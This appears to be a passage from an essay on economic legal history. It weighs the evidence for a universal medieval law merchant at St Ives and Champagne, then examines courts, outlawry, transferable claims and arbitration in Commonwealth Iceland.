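Merchants might have had a law of their own whether or not the fairs had private judges. In the traditional account, they created a commercial law that was much the same everywhere and applied it in their own courts. The German legal historian Levin Goldschmidt made this case in the nineteenth century. Among later legal scholars, Harold Berman wrote that merchants organised the international fairs and formed courts to run them, and Leon Trakman wrote that these courts recognised the merchants' capacity to regulate their own affairs. The economist Bruce Benson (2010) goes furthest, describing a privately made, judged and enforced law that governed nearly all commerce in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century.

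Some old English sources describe a universal law merchant. In 1473 the chancellor allowed a foreign merchant's case to go forward under the law merchant, which he called "law universal throughout the world". The merchant Gerard Malynes wrote in 1622 that all kingdoms accepted the merchants' customary law. Both statements date from long after the fairs' peak. The evidence for private enforcement is weaker still. Greif complained that Benson's 1989 article on the subject cited only one historical study, by Trakman, which examined the law's content, not its enforcement.

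### The court rolls of St Ives

Sachs tested the traditional account against the records of St Ives, a village in eastern England that had one of the country's largest fairs. Fourteen annual rolls of the fair's court survive from between 1270 and 1324, more than for any other English fair of the time. Sachs wrote the study as an undergraduate thesis at Harvard and later revised it into the article *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006).

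Merchants took part in judging. In 1311 two servants of an abbot claimed that a horse seized for another man's debt belonged to their master. The court asked all the merchants at the fair, English and foreign, whether servants could swear to this on his behalf, and they answered that the law merchant allowed it. Sachs points out that this was less unusual than it seems, because in ordinary manor courts nearby, local people who owed the lord labour and rents also gave the judgments.

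The court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, who held the fair by royal grant. His officers collected fines, seized goods and took people to jail. In 1275 one man promised the abbot a third of whatever he won in a lawsuit in return for help, which would have been pointless if merchants had controlled the court. Sachs found no organised ostracism, and some defendants appear in the rolls repeatedly, so losing a case evidently did not stop people from trading.

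Of the 332 cases that Sachs examined in two published selections, only 11 mention a decision "according to the law merchant". The editors chose cases for what they revealed about commercial law, so the phrase was probably even rarer in the full rolls. But because clerks seldom recorded the legal reasons for a judgment, the low count does not prove that merchants' customs were unimportant.

The conflicts between rules are better evidence. The comparison below uses Sachs's examples from court records, town customs and *Lex Mercatoria*, a legal treatise from about the 1280s.

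| Question | At St Ives | Elsewhere in England and Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| When could a creditor take an absent debtor's seized goods? | At the close of the fair, according to a record of 1255, though some creditors waited over a year | After a year and a day at Stamford (1281); at the next year's fair at Boston (1301) |
| Did a token payment, called a God's penny, make a sale final? | Yes (1291) | At Preston the seller could cancel by repaying double; at Waterford the buyer could withdraw for 10 shillings |
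| Could a defendant clear himself of a debt by swearing an oath? | Yes, regularly | No, according to *Lex Mercatoria* |

The rules at the St Ives fair changed from case to case. Gerard of Cologne needed five people to swear with him before he could recover his casks of wine, while others claiming seized goods needed only two. In each case the court said it was following merchants' law.

In 1315 Simon Dederic, a cloth merchant from northern France, took a St Ives case to the royal court of King's Bench. The fair court had handed over his goods when the fair closed. He insisted that the law merchant required every fair in the kingdom to keep such goods until the following year, while the abbot's bailiff insisted that it required the opposite. The judges did not know who was right, so they summoned 48 merchants from four cities to tell them. The verdict does not survive. One of the two men may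 have been lying, but if every merchant had known the rule, the 48 could easily have exposed the lie.

These details of procedure matter to the traditional account because much of what the St Ives court called merchants' law was procedure. Sachs accepts that merchants may still have shared broad principles, such as speedy justice. But one of the court's few substantive rules of merchants' law was that any merchant could claim a share in a butcher's bargain, which would have done little to support international trade.

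A court could be predictable without a universal law. In 1293 William Martin, who owed £11 to a London cloth merchant, produced a receipt in the St Ives court two days after his first hearing. The plaintiff called it a forgery, and Sachs thinks he was almost certainly right. The court refused to investigate because its rules did not let anyone challenge another person's sealed document, and Martin went free. Sachs infers that Martin knew the rule and counted on it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers and sellers only need to predict the rulings of the institution they share, and local rules can be enough to let them do so.

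### Custom, contracts and brokers

The legal historian Emily Kadens went further in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), arguing that merchants neither had a universal customary law nor needed one. According to Kadens, the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes, which people could copy, while custom was harder to move without changing it. Differences between towns did not stop merchants from trading, because they could hire local brokers. An Italian buying wool in England, for example, could hire one who knew whether a God's penny made the purchase final.

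Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, adds that local governments protected merchants' legal rights, which left little need for a specialised law. Kadens also lists more than a dozen works of legal history, going back to 1979, that reject the traditional account, and complains that lawyers and economists keep repeating it. Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, similarly found that merchants at English fairs often sued in the ordinary local courts, which used formal procedures and old methods of proof.

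The Champagne evidence supports the same conclusion, though little is known about how the fairs' courts worked. Edwards and Ogilvie found no mention of a law merchant in the records of the courts that merchants used there. The wardens referred to the custom of the fairs, but that custom rested on privileges the ruler had granted. Merchants clearly had customs, and courts often consulted them, but there is very little support for the claim that these customs formed a single law independent of rulers.

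### What is left of the 1990 model

The proof in the 1990 paper does not depend on this history, so it still holds. But the paper also used the fairs to argue that long-distance trade grew without state enforcement, and that argument fails.

Milgrom and his co-authors noted that merchants at the fairs did not have to ask a judge about their partners. They argued that control over entry served the same purpose, because officials would jail anyone they caught cheating. Greif objected that a known cheat would stay away for fear of jail, whether or not other merchants would have traded with him. He also doubted that officials could recognise cheats, since forged documents were common and a cheat could send someone else to trade for him. The enquiry fee in Milgrom's model has no known counterpart at the fairs.

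Reputation surely mattered at the Champagne fairs too. Edwards and Ogilvie think it very unlikely that informal enforcement was absent. The fairs therefore cannot show how much either courts or reputation would have achieved alone.

In December 2025, Almendares acknowledged the doubts about whether the law merchant existed as a legal code but still found the model useful for disputes that are too expensive to litigate. That use of the theory is reasonable, but anyone who wants to build such an institution will need evidence from outside Champagne that people obey a judge who cannot force them to pay.

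## Courts and outlawry in medieval Iceland

Unlike a creditor at the Champagne fairs, an Icelander who won a lawsuit had no officials to help him enforce the judgment. The law helped him mainly by making it dangerous to protect the loser.

Historians reconstruct the procedure mostly from Grágás, which survives in two thirteenth-century manuscripts. *Law and Fiction in Medieval Iceland* argues that the men who wrote these manuscripts lived under the Norwegian king and chose older legal material that made the Commonwealth look like a time of freedom and equality. In *Parties to court actions in Saga Age Iceland, 930-1030 AD*, Neff (1982) compared the laws with 118 lawsuits from sagas and early histories. She thought the law's main lines had probably changed little since the early eleventh century, but she did not trust Grágás for the details of the earlier law.

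### Chieftains and assemblies

A chieftain (*goði*) led a group of followers rather than a territory. Every farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, and his household went with him. According to Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law*, a farmer could choose any chieftain in his quarter of the country who would accept him, and could switch once a year. A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, share, give away or leave to his heirs.

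Three chieftains together held a local assembly each spring and chose its judges, who worked more like a modern jury than professional judges. There were thirteen of these assemblies, which matches the thirty-nine chieftaincies in Grágás. In June the chieftains and some of their followers rode to the Althing for two weeks. A chieftain who arrived late without good reason paid a fine and lost his chieftaincy, according to the translated extracts in Canadian Mysteries' *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*.

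At the Althing, the chieftains sat in the Law Council, which made new laws and granted exceptions to old ones. The law-speaker, who served for three years, recited a third of the law each summer at the Law Rock. A new law lapsed if he left it out of the recital. He had no power to enforce anything and could take sides in lawsuits like any private man, but he had to tell anyone who asked what the law was.

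Around 965 the Icelanders divided the country into quarters and gave each one a court at the Althing. A Quarter Court heard disputes between people from different local assemblies and cases that a local assembly had failed to resolve. A plaintiff could also take a case directly to a Quarter Court if more than a three-mark fine was at stake. Quarter Court judges sometimes split so that neither side won. From about 1004 a Fifth Court settled those cases by majority vote. It also tried people for perverting the course of justice.

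Before then, a man who expected an unfair judgment occasionally challenged his opponent to a duel. The sagas date the ban on duelling to about 1006. Neff cites earlier scholars who connected the ban with the new court, which gave some frustrated litigants another way to seek justice.

### From a killing to a settlement or judgment

Medieval Icelandic law required a killer to admit the killing openly. A killer who kept quiet was guilty of murder, which the law treated as a worse crime than an acknowledged killing. This gave killers a reason to identify themselves in a country without detectives.

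No public prosecutor brings a suit for Orm's killing. The right to sue goes to Orm's son if he is free-born, at least sixteen and mentally able to manage his inheritance. If Orm has no such son, the right goes to his father, then to his brothers, then to more distant relatives. Women could receive compensation for a killing but could not bring the suit.

Orm's son gives public notice of the wounds and names Ketil as the killer. Ketil may not then attend the assembly, so somebody else has to speak for him. If he goes anyway, he becomes liable to lesser outlawry and loses any defence he has there. A prosecutor could have abused this rule by naming all of his enemies, so in wounding cases the law let the victim exclude only one man for each wound, up to three.

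The son next summons Ketil, either in person or by an announcement at the Law Rock, and calls nine neighbours as a panel. Miller (2024), in *Grágás and the Legal Culture of Commonwealth Iceland*, pays particular attention to neighbours' role in legal procedure. Panel members had to own a debt-free cow, or something of similar value, for each person they supported or employed. They stated whether the accused had done what the charge alleged, and the judges then ruled.

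Ketil's side might argue that Orm had deserved to die. A man could lawfully kill someone he caught having sex with his wife, for example. The killer could summon the dead man and ask the court to declare that he had died an outlaw, so that nobody could claim compensation for his death.

Many cases never reached a judgment, because the two sides agreed to let arbitrators decide. Andreas Heusler, whose figures Neff quotes, counted 119 lawsuits in the sagas. The parties settled 60, courts decided 50, and violence stopped the other nine. The written law forbade settling a killing without the Law Council's permission, but Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) note in *Outcasting* that people in the sagas seem to have ignored this rule. Arbitrators could impose outlawry as well as compensation, provided the terms had been clear when the accused agreed to settle.

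Ketil has good reason to settle, since the penalty in Grágás for an unlawful killing is full outlawry. If he pays the agreed compensation, he can keep his farm. If he refuses to settle, or agrees and then fails to pay, Orm's son can go to court.

For some offences, the law offered a choice between payment and outlawry. Canadian Mysteries' *Law in “Egil’s Saga”* quotes Steinar's case against Thorstein for killing his slaves. Steinar demanded lesser outlawry for each slave, the penalty if the killer did not pay compensation before the third sunrise. Two sentences of lesser outlawry counted as one of full outlawry, so Thorstein could have lost far more than the price of the slaves.

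### Lesser and full outlawry

A lesser outlaw had to spend three years abroad. He had three summers to find passage, and until he left he could live at three permitted places and travel between them. The law still protected him there, and his relatives could sue anyone who killed him. If he failed to leave Iceland, he became a full outlaw.

A full outlaw lost the law's protection for life, and the man who had prosecuted him had a duty to kill him. Anyone who sheltered him or helped him leave the country risked outlawry too.

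Both kinds of outlaw lost their property. Hathaway and Shapiro describe how a special court met at the outlaw's home to divide it. The court first set aside what belonged to his wife and then paid his creditors. The prosecutor took half of what remained. The other half went to the men of the district or quarter, who used it to support the outlaw's dependants, or other needy people if he had none.

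Suppose Ketil's farm and goods are worth 100 cows. His wife keeps the 30 cows' worth that belongs to her, and his creditors receive the 20 he owes them. Orm's son receives 25, and the district receives the other 25 to bring up Ketil's children. Ketil's creditors and his wife's family therefore don't need to oppose the sentence to protect their own money, and the neighbours have less reason to fear having to feed his household. Anyone responsible for holding this court who failed to do so could also be outlawed.

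The law regulated how people killed outlaws. Men who captured one could not take him more than a bowshot away before killing him. They had to cover the body in a place with no arable land or meadow, where no water ran towards a house.

An outlaw could ease his sentence by killing other outlaws or having friends kill them. Killing one gave him time to go abroad, as a lesser outlaw had. Killing two reduced his sentence to lesser outlawry, and killing three ended it. Outlaws who might otherwise have banded together in the hills therefore had reason to fear one another. The Law Council could also ease a sentence if nobody objected.

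### Why people enforced judgments

Money was one reason to prosecute. Orm's son could expect compensation if Ketil settled and half of Ketil's remaining property if he did not. Neff also found signs that a successful prosecutor could accept a payment to have the outlaw's sentence reduced. A judgment could therefore be worth money even to a prosecutor who did not want to hunt the outlaw down.

A man who ignored a court's judgment lost honour and support in his community, and a family that let a killing pass looked weak. Neff found very few rules in Grágás that clearly required anyone to prosecute, and one rule on wrongful land sales explicitly allowed the injured man not to. The law set out who could sue, but much of relatives' motivation to do so came from family loyalty and fear of shame.

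A chieftain's backing could decide whether a prosecutor dared to continue. The chieftain had an interest in helping, because farmers who felt neglected could join a rival the following year. But he could also turn a farmer away, so a poor or quarrelsome man may have had little choice of chieftain. Most of the help chieftains gave must have been informal, because Grágás gave them only a limited formal role in other people's lawsuits. They prosecuted the killers of some foreigners, for example, and could take over from relatives who were absent or unwilling.

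Neighbours with no stake in the quarrel had the least to gain from enforcing Ketil's outlawry, but they also had the fewest duties. They did not have to chase him, only to refuse him food, shelter and a place on a ship, which was easy unless he was a brother or a close friend. The man who had won the case, or his heir if he had died, could sue anyone who helped Ketil, so the system did not rely on strangers to punish helpers.

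*Ordered Anarchy*, a study of how the Commonwealth's legal order developed, gives more weight to Icelanders' expectation that they would deal with one another again. That expectation probably made them more reluctant to break agreements. It explains less about killings, because the victim is dead and his family may not want any further dealings with the killer.

### Selling or giving away a claim

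Some victims were too poor, too old or too isolated to sue a powerful neighbour. Icelandic law let them transfer the claim to someone stronger, who prosecuted in their place.

Suppose Ketil wounds a poor man, whose claim is worth 40 ounces of silver. Taking witnesses and supporters to the Althing would cost 10 ounces. On his own, the victim has one chance in ten of making Ketil pay, so on average he would recover 4 ounces and lose 6 after costs. He will not sue, and Ketil knows it. A chieftain with many followers has nine chances in ten, so he can expect to recover 36 ounces and keep 26 after costs. If he buys the claim for less than 26 ounces, both he and the victim are better off. Because the victim can sell his claim, Ketil has to expect a lawsuit that he will probably lose.

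If only one chieftain is willing to take the case, he can still offer the victim almost nothing for the claim, because it is worthless to the victim unless he sells it. The transfer does more to deter Ketil than to compensate his victim.

Some laws limited what a stronger man could take. Under a rule in Grágás that the manuscript marks as new, a prosecutor who acted for a woman, or for a man who could not sue, kept a third of the compensation. A similar rule covered people who begged because of illness or old age. If the person entitled to prosecute for such a beggar neglected to do so, the beggar came to own the case.

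The law treated claims as property in other ways. If someone killed a man who was working off a debt, the dead man's relatives had to pay the debt before they could sue. If they didn't, the creditor had the right to sue the killer. A dependant could transfer a money claim, but not to a woman or to a man unfit to travel to the assembly. A man was fit if he could ride for a full day, catch his hobbled horse at a resting place, and find his way alone through country he knew.

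People also gave up property for protection before anyone had wronged them. Byock (2023), in *Viking Age Iceland*, describes a farmer named Ulfar who needed support and transferred his property to a man named Arnkel in return for a promise of protection. They sealed the agreement with a formal handshake. Arnkel ignored the inheritance rights of another family, the sons of Thorbrand. They had expected to inherit the property, and the agreement set Arnkel against them.

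### Friedman's defence of private enforcement

Transferable legal claims are central to the economist David Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), which introduced many economists to medieval Iceland. Friedman wrote that Iceland's institutions "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to test how far markets could replace government, a remark Kerekes and Williamson quote.

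Critics of private enforcement often say that it leaves the poor and weak defenceless. Friedman answered that an Icelandic victim owned a claim against the offender and could sell it or give it to someone able to collect, so an attack on even the poorest man could lead to punishment. This is a good answer when someone strong is willing to take the case, but a weaker one when the offender is a chieftain or a friend of every chieftain nearby, because few people will then want the claim at any price.

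A powerful offender might also refuse to pay. Friedman replied that a court judgment changed the balance of strength between the two sides. Suppose Ketil and Orm's son each have twelve armed supporters, so neither dares to attack. Once the court outlaws Ketil, anyone who shelters him risks outlawry and the loss of his own farm. If his supporters wound a man on the other side, that man has a new claim, and his relatives have a reason to join the fight. The men helping Orm's son face no such danger for attacking Ketil. If four of Ketil's supporters go home, the remaining eight are outnumbered and have more reason to leave.

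This works only if the two sides start out fairly close in strength. A man with 200 supporters could lose a third of them and still be safe from Orm's son. Friedman accepted this limit and argued that the system worked while power was spread among many chieftains, as it was for much of the Commonwealth's history.

Kerekes and Williamson extend the argument by comparing Icelandic law to a competitive market, in which farmers chose among chieftains and useful rules emerged without a central planner. The right to change chieftains each year does resemble a customer's right to change suppliers. But Kerekes and Williamson also report that the law limited the number of chieftaincies, so a newcomer had to buy, inherit or share an existing one. The Law Council, where the chieftains sat, also made one law for the whole country, so a farmer who changed chieftains still lived under the same law.

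### The law-speaker and the court's verdict

Friedman explains why someone would prosecute Ketil, but an outlaw can survive for years if half the district still feeds him. For outlawry to work, his neighbours must know that he is an outlaw and that others know it too. Hadfield and Weingast include Iceland among the historical cases they reinterpret using their model of collective punishment, and treat the law-speaker as Iceland's classification institution.

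The law-speaker fits several parts of the model well. He recited general rules to a crowd from all over the country, so each listener knew that the others had heard them. The three-year cycle of recitation made it hard to change the law unnoticed. A farmer who was unsure of a rule could ask him about it before acting. After the Althing, each district held an autumn meeting where those who had attended reported its business to those who had stayed home.

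Agreement was especially important when someone killed an outlaw. If Ketil's neighbours thought the law still protected him, they would see his killer like any other and expect Ketil's family to sue. The killer was safe only if everyone accepted the court's judgment. People therefore learned from a public verdict both whom to avoid and whom they could kill without facing a lawsuit.

The law-speaker did only part of this work. He recited the rules from memory, but judges decided whether Ketil had broken them, and the Law Council could change them. The Althing as a whole matches the classification institution better than the law-speaker alone.

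Motives in Iceland also differed from those in the model, where buyers join a boycott only to get better protection later. An Icelandic prosecutor could take half of the outlaw's property, and a neighbour who helped the outlaw could lose his own property. The Icelandic case supports the claim that public rulings help people coordinate punishment, but because people had these other motives, it cannot show that the hope of future protection would have been enough to make them take part.

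### Enforcement by exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro use Iceland to answer sceptics of international law. They call their alternative to police enforcement "outcasting", which means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. For example, a country that breaks a trade agreement may lose trading privileges. The institution that makes or applies the rules can leave outcasting to others, as Icelandic courts left it to private people.

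Penalties in medieval Iceland grew heavier if a man defied them. A petty offence carried a three-mark fine. If the offender did not pay, he became liable to lesser outlawry, and if he then stayed in the country, to full outlawry. Most people could therefore see that they were better off accepting the early penalty. Full outlawry relied on the rest of the population for enforcement. Anyone could kill the outlaw, and no one was allowed to help him. In a cold country with scarce food, losing his farm and his neighbours' help could be enough to ruin him.

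Iceland is an awkward example of outcasting because Hathaway and Shapiro define it as nonviolent. If nobody could lawfully attack an outlaw, he might have stayed on his farm with a few armed relatives and defied the court. They acknowledge that Icelandic law used violence as well as exclusion, but they treat exclusion as the main method. They also point out that killing an outlaw was dangerous and that most people were not eager to try. Even so, the threat of death helps explain why a lesser outlaw would board a ship. Iceland is therefore much better evidence that a legal system can leave force to private people than that it can do without force.

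They also exclude private settlements from their definition of law enforcement, although the parties settled about half of the saga lawsuits that Heusler counted. A killer who paid compensation because he feared outlawry was responding to the law just as much as one who obeyed a judgment. Counting such settlements would strengthen their argument that Icelandic law affected behaviour.

Hathaway and Shapiro's other medieval example is the Catholic Church, which could not execute wrongdoers itself but could excommunicate them. Under major excommunication, other Christians could not talk, eat or do business with the offender. They present Iceland and the Church as separate systems that relied on similar punishments. But Walgenbach (2021) argues in *Excommunication and Outlawry in the Legal World of Medieval Iceland* that church law helped shape outlawry as it appears in Icelandic laws and sagas.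 If so, the two cases are not independent evidence, and some rules on shunning outlaws may date from after the tenth-century courts that supposedly applied them.

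## How well private enforcement worked in Iceland, and why it ended

Historians have to use the sagas to find out whether killers suffered the penalties in Grágás, and they disagree about how far to trust the sagas. Byock points out that Jón Jóhannesson's work on early Iceland mentioned almost none of the events in the sagas of Icelanders (family sagas).

According to Sigurðsson in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, Miller thinks the family sagas reflect the period from about 1120 to 1260. If Miller is right, they are weak evidence for the tenth century. There is also little to check them against. Mundal (2019) observes in *The View of Blood Vengeance in Medieval Norwegian Sources* that the idea of Norse society as a feuding society comes essentially from Icelandic sagas. The contemporary sagas are a better guide to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, though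 they too concentrate on powerful men.

### How disputes ended

Besides the lawsuits, Heusler found 297 acts of vengeance and 104 arbitrations in the sagas, according to Neff. That is about six acts of vengeance for each of the 50 cases that courts decided.

But Heusler counted acts of revenge, not disputes, and one feud could include several killings, a lawsuit and a settlement. In *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas* (1984), Byock also objected to sorting cases by whether they ended in court, because agreements made elsewhere could still impose fines and banishment. Many settlements failed and led to new quarrels. Heusler's figures therefore do not show how often any method of resolving disputes succeeded.

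Sigurðsson instead followed each dispute until it reached a lasting settlement, and concluded that almost all major disputes ended in arbitration. Chieftains took part in about three-quarters of the arbitrations he studied, churchmen in a quarter and householders in a fifth. The shares add up to more than 100% because arbitrators from different groups sometimes sat together.

The two sides shook hands on a promise to accept the arbitrators' decision and usually agreed beforehand on the kind of penalty. Each side normally named the same number of arbitrators, who compared the injuries and made one side pay the difference. If one side's injuries were worth 30 cows and the other's 20, the payment would be 10 cows. Injuries had no fixed price, and the award depended partly on how much honour was at stake.

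People accepted arbitration awards partly because rejecting one insulted the arbitrators, who were usually at least as powerful as the parties. Around 1180, the wife of the chieftain Pall Solvason tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Pall let Sturla set his own compensation, and Sturla demanded the value of 240 cows. Pall then turned to Jon Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in the country, who got the payment cut to the value of 30 cows. Jon also gave Sturla gifts and fostered his son.

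Mediators often had something to lose if a quarrel continued, even though nobody had wronged them. Byock and Miller stress the mediators' goodwill, but Sigurðsson replies that many were friends or relatives of both sides and could not support one without failing the other.

Arbitration could also hold the legal community together. In 999 or 1000, Christians and pagans at the Althing declared that they no longer shared one law. Both sides agreed to let the law-speaker, Thorgeir, decide. Thorgeir, though a pagan, ruled that everyone should become Christian but that the old laws allowing people to eat horsemeat and abandon unwanted infants would stand. The story comes from Ari's *Book of Icelanders*, written more than a century later.

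Most arbitration fits Hadfield and Weingast's model less well than the law-speaker's recitals do, because its outcome was hard to predict. Icelandic arbitrators did not have to follow formal rules of evidence, and Sigurðsson thinks that reconciling the parties mattered more than following Grágás to the letter. A farmer could know that a killing was wrong but not how much the arbitrators would make the killer pay.

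### A verdict that nobody could carry out

Chieftains relied on arbitration partly because a court judgment was hard to enforce against another chieftain. Hvamm-Sturla's quarrel with the chieftain Einar Thorgilsson lasted about fourteen years. Around 1157 Einar's sister had a child by Thorvard, an in-law of Sturla's, and they tried to hide this from Einar. When Einar accused him, Thorvard offered to carry hot iron, an ordeal that people believed would reveal the truth. Thorvard passed, and Bishop Klaeng, who judged the result, fined Einar.

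Einar later discovered that Thorvard was the father and that Sturla had known. He raised the matter at the Althing, where mediation failed and the dispute went to court. Einar had still not paid the bishop's fine, and Sturla went to another court. Both men were sentenced to three years' exile.

Each then seized property from the other. The next summer, on his way to the Althing, Einar looted Sturla's farm and set fire to it. Bishop Klaeng gave a new award, which did not satisfy Sturla. In 1171 the two chieftains fought a battle, which Einar lost. They agreed to let Jon Loptsson and Gizur Hallsson, the two most powerful chieftains in Iceland, arbitrate, and the award at the Althing of 1172 ended the quarrel.

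The court judgments could not coordinate anyone, because they condemned both Einar and Sturla, and each man's followers could call the other man an outlaw. Even a judgment against only one of them might have failed. Sigurðsson argues that a chieftain who won a case against an equal could be unable to enforce the judgment, and that chieftains used lawsuits to put pressure on their opponents.

He regards this long quarrel as an exception, since most cases ended within weeks or months. But it took two unusually powerful arbitrators to end it, and such arbitrators would not always be available.

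### How violent Iceland was

Firth (2012), in *Coercion, vengeance, feud and accommodation*, estimated homicide rates from the contemporary sagas and found them comparable with estimates for the rural population elsewhere in medieval Europe. This suggests that private enforcement did not make Iceland unusually deadly. However, the accuracy of this estimate depends on how many killings the saga writers left out, and they had little reason to record the death of a farmhand.

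The two kinds of saga also differ on what followed a killing. In the family sagas, a farmer who killed someone faced flight, outlawry or death. A chieftain might escape justice, but most chieftains who started killings were drawn into feuds. In the contemporary sagas, ordinary homicides led to revenge killings less often, and those revenge killings did not lead to feuds. Firth concludes that Icelandic society was very unequal and that people who spoke of repaying a wrong were often trying to gain the upper hand.

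The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar and his colleagues counted killings in three family sagas that name 1,020 people. About 18 percent of the men were murdered, according to Science News' *Big Viking families nurtured murder*. Killers had nearly three times as many relatives as their victims, and those who killed five or more people came from the largest families, according to Science News Explores' *Big Viking families got away with murder*.

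The 18 percent is not a homicide rate for Iceland, because storytellers named people who took part in quarrels and left out most who did not. The difference in family size is more informative, since a victim with few relatives had few people to sue or avenge him, so killing him was less risky. But the difference may partly reflect sagas naming more relatives for their main characters, who did much of the killing.

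*Violence in Medieval Iceland*, by the legal scholar Gogłoza, argues that the sagas mostly describe conflicts among chieftains and wealthy farmers, the only people who could afford long feuds, and that poorer people's disputes were less bloody. Byock wrote in *Conflict in Medieval Europe* (2003) that Icelanders "only killed in moderation". Firth's estimates make this believable, but a low homicide rate does not show that weak victims got justice, because they may have put up with more mistreatment.

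### Living standards under private enforcement

Friedman's account made Iceland a favourite example for anarcho-capitalists, who want private institutions to replace government completely. *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane*, a 2020 paper by the economists Geloso and Leeson, compares heights, wages and population growth to test whether Icelanders were poorer than medieval Europeans who lived partly under a government.

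Better-fed children grow taller, so skeletons give some evidence of how well Icelanders ate. Icelandic skeletons from the ninth to eleventh centuries average 172.3 centimetres, and those from the twelfth to sixteenth average 175.2. Averages for Norway range from 170 to 173.3, for England from 167 to 171.8 and for Sweden from 172.8 to 176. Icelanders therefore seem to have been no worse fed than most of their neighbours. But the 175.2 average comes from six skeletons, some of which may date from long after the Commonwealth ended, and nobody knows whether the dead were rich or poor. Geloso and Leeson also note that people in a more equal society can be taller on average without being richer.

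They based the Icelandic wage on Friedman's estimate of what a woman could earn by making cloth. They updated it, then raised it by a third because Englishmen earned about that much more than Englishwomen. This gave an Icelandic man about 48 grams of silver a year around 1200, compared with 311 in England in the 1260s. Because prices differed, they also calculated what each wage would buy. They reduced the English wage by a quarter to a half to allow for payments to feudal lords.

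| A man's yearly wage would buy | England, before payments to lords | England, after payments | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef (pounds) | 996 | 498–747 | 739 |
| Wool (pounds) | 111 | 56–83 | 142 |
| Butter (pounds) | 269 | 135–202 | 106 |
| Cheese (pounds) | 520 | 260–390 | 106 |
| Tallow (pounds) | 220 | 110–165 | 106 |
| Dried fish | 320 | 160–240 | 319 |

Geloso and Leeson call the result ambiguous but slightly favourable to Iceland. It depends heavily on the deduction, and they made none for the rent that many Icelandic farmers paid to landlords. The beef figure is also uncertain because it assumes that a slaughtered cow yielded 750 pounds, a weight from nineteenth-century Canada that they admit may be too high. If Icelandic cows yielded half that, the wage would buy only about 370 pounds of beef, less than any of the English figures. They add that their price for a cow was probably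 too high as well, which would partly offset this.

Iceland's population grew from about 30,000 in 925 to 70,000 in 1100, faster than in the British Isles, France or Germany. But settlers had only recently arrived on an empty island, where the population might grow quickly under any legal system. Geloso and Leeson reply that good land was scarce. Between 1100 and 1200, Iceland's population did not grow, while those of the other three places grew by 29 to 50 percent. Geloso and Leeson attribute Iceland's lack of growth to its distance from the expanding trade of continental Europe and possibly to emigration. Historians' population figures for this period are little more than educated guesses.

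The comparison makes it unlikely that the lack of a state left Icelanders much poorer than their neighbours, but it cannot isolate the effect of private enforcement, because climate, land and access to trade also differed.

### Who could choose a protector

Gogłoza (2018) argues in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* that modern anarchists have projected their own ideals onto Iceland. Most Icelanders lived on scattered farms about a kilometre apart, and individuals owned the land and could sell it, although social anarchists, who favour communal ownership, describe a country of self-governing villages. Chieftains competed for followers, but most people had no say in which chieftain they followed, whereas anarcho-capitalists describe customers choosing freely among competing protectors.

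Only a farmer who owned or rented a farm, or a tenant with his own dairy herd, could make that choice. Around 1100, Iceland's 4,560 tax-paying farmers had full political rights, in a population of perhaps 60,000. The population figure includes their wives and children, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the exclusion, but labourers and servants had no choice of their own. An able-bodied person with no fixed home risked full outlawry, and people could drive him away or castrate him without penalty. Slavery probably lasted until the mid-eleventh century, and debt slavery continued throughout the Commonwealth.

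Tenants could legally change chieftains, but doing so was risky if their chieftain also owned the farm and the livestock. Gogłoza quotes the historian Orri Vésteinsson, who estimated that 2,500 farms were leased in the twelfth century and thought that their tenants were politically free only in a technical sense. If all those tenants were among the 4,560 farmers with full rights, they made up more than half of that group. Sigurðsson puts the share of tenants at no more than a quarter, even in the thirteenth century, and thinks they were fairly independent. How much chieftains really competed with each other depends largely on how many farmers were tenants and how independent those tenants were.

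Byock writes that even independent farmers could protect their rights against a chieftain only when they agreed among themselves to oppose his unreasonable demands. A farmer who resisted alone would make himself worse off and achieve little, like a lone boycotter in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

Followers who did act together could strongly influence their chieftain. In a feud that Byock describes in *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas*, a chieftain named Brodd-Helgi kept his rival Geitir out of court, refused reasonable settlements, and robbed or killed Geitir's followers. The survivors told Geitir that they would leave him unless he stood up to Helgi, and he turned to violence. Their right to leave pushed Geitir to defend them, but also to escalate the feud.

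Poor victims also depended on powerful men when they transferred their legal claims, a practice Friedman had defended. Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, accepts that such transfers left almost nobody completely defenceless. But in the sagas the stronger party nearly always dictated the terms, and some victims gave up their claims under threat of violence. Neff likewise found that men had fairly equal rights in court, but practical problems severely reduced this equality. Her examples include chieftains who abused their followers' trust and people who enriched themselves by helping others with lawsuits.

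Gogłoza's criticism is a good reason not to call Iceland a free market in law, but it does not show that enforcement failed. He directs much of his criticism at writers who later relied on Friedman's original article, which he describes as a historical case study rather than a political argument.

### From dozens of chieftains to about seven

Early Iceland had several dozen chieftains. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families dominated the country, and according to Sigurðsson there were only about seven chieftains in the years after 1220. The leading families fought one another for control over the following decades, known as the Age of the Sturlungs after one of them, until Iceland submitted to the Norwegian king in 1262–64. Iceland Review (2016) reports that some historians consider calling these conflicts "civil wars" an overstatement and point out that the preceding centuries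 were hardly peaceful.

The loss of independent chieftains weakened enforcement. If one family acquired all three chieftaincies at a local assembly, it could choose every judge there. The nearest rival chieftain might live too far away to protect a farmer who unfairly lost a case there. Arbitration between chieftains also became harder, because few men were powerful enough to impose a settlement on the leaders of the great families.

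King Hakon of Norway increasingly filled that role. Chieftains wanted his support against their rivals, and he made them his retainers, who owed him personal loyalty. Under the law that governed retainers, the king or his appointees settled disputes between them. In 1242, for the first time, a retainer asked the king to rule on a dispute with a chieftain who was not a retainer. Over time, chieftains gave the king their chieftaincies in return for his support.

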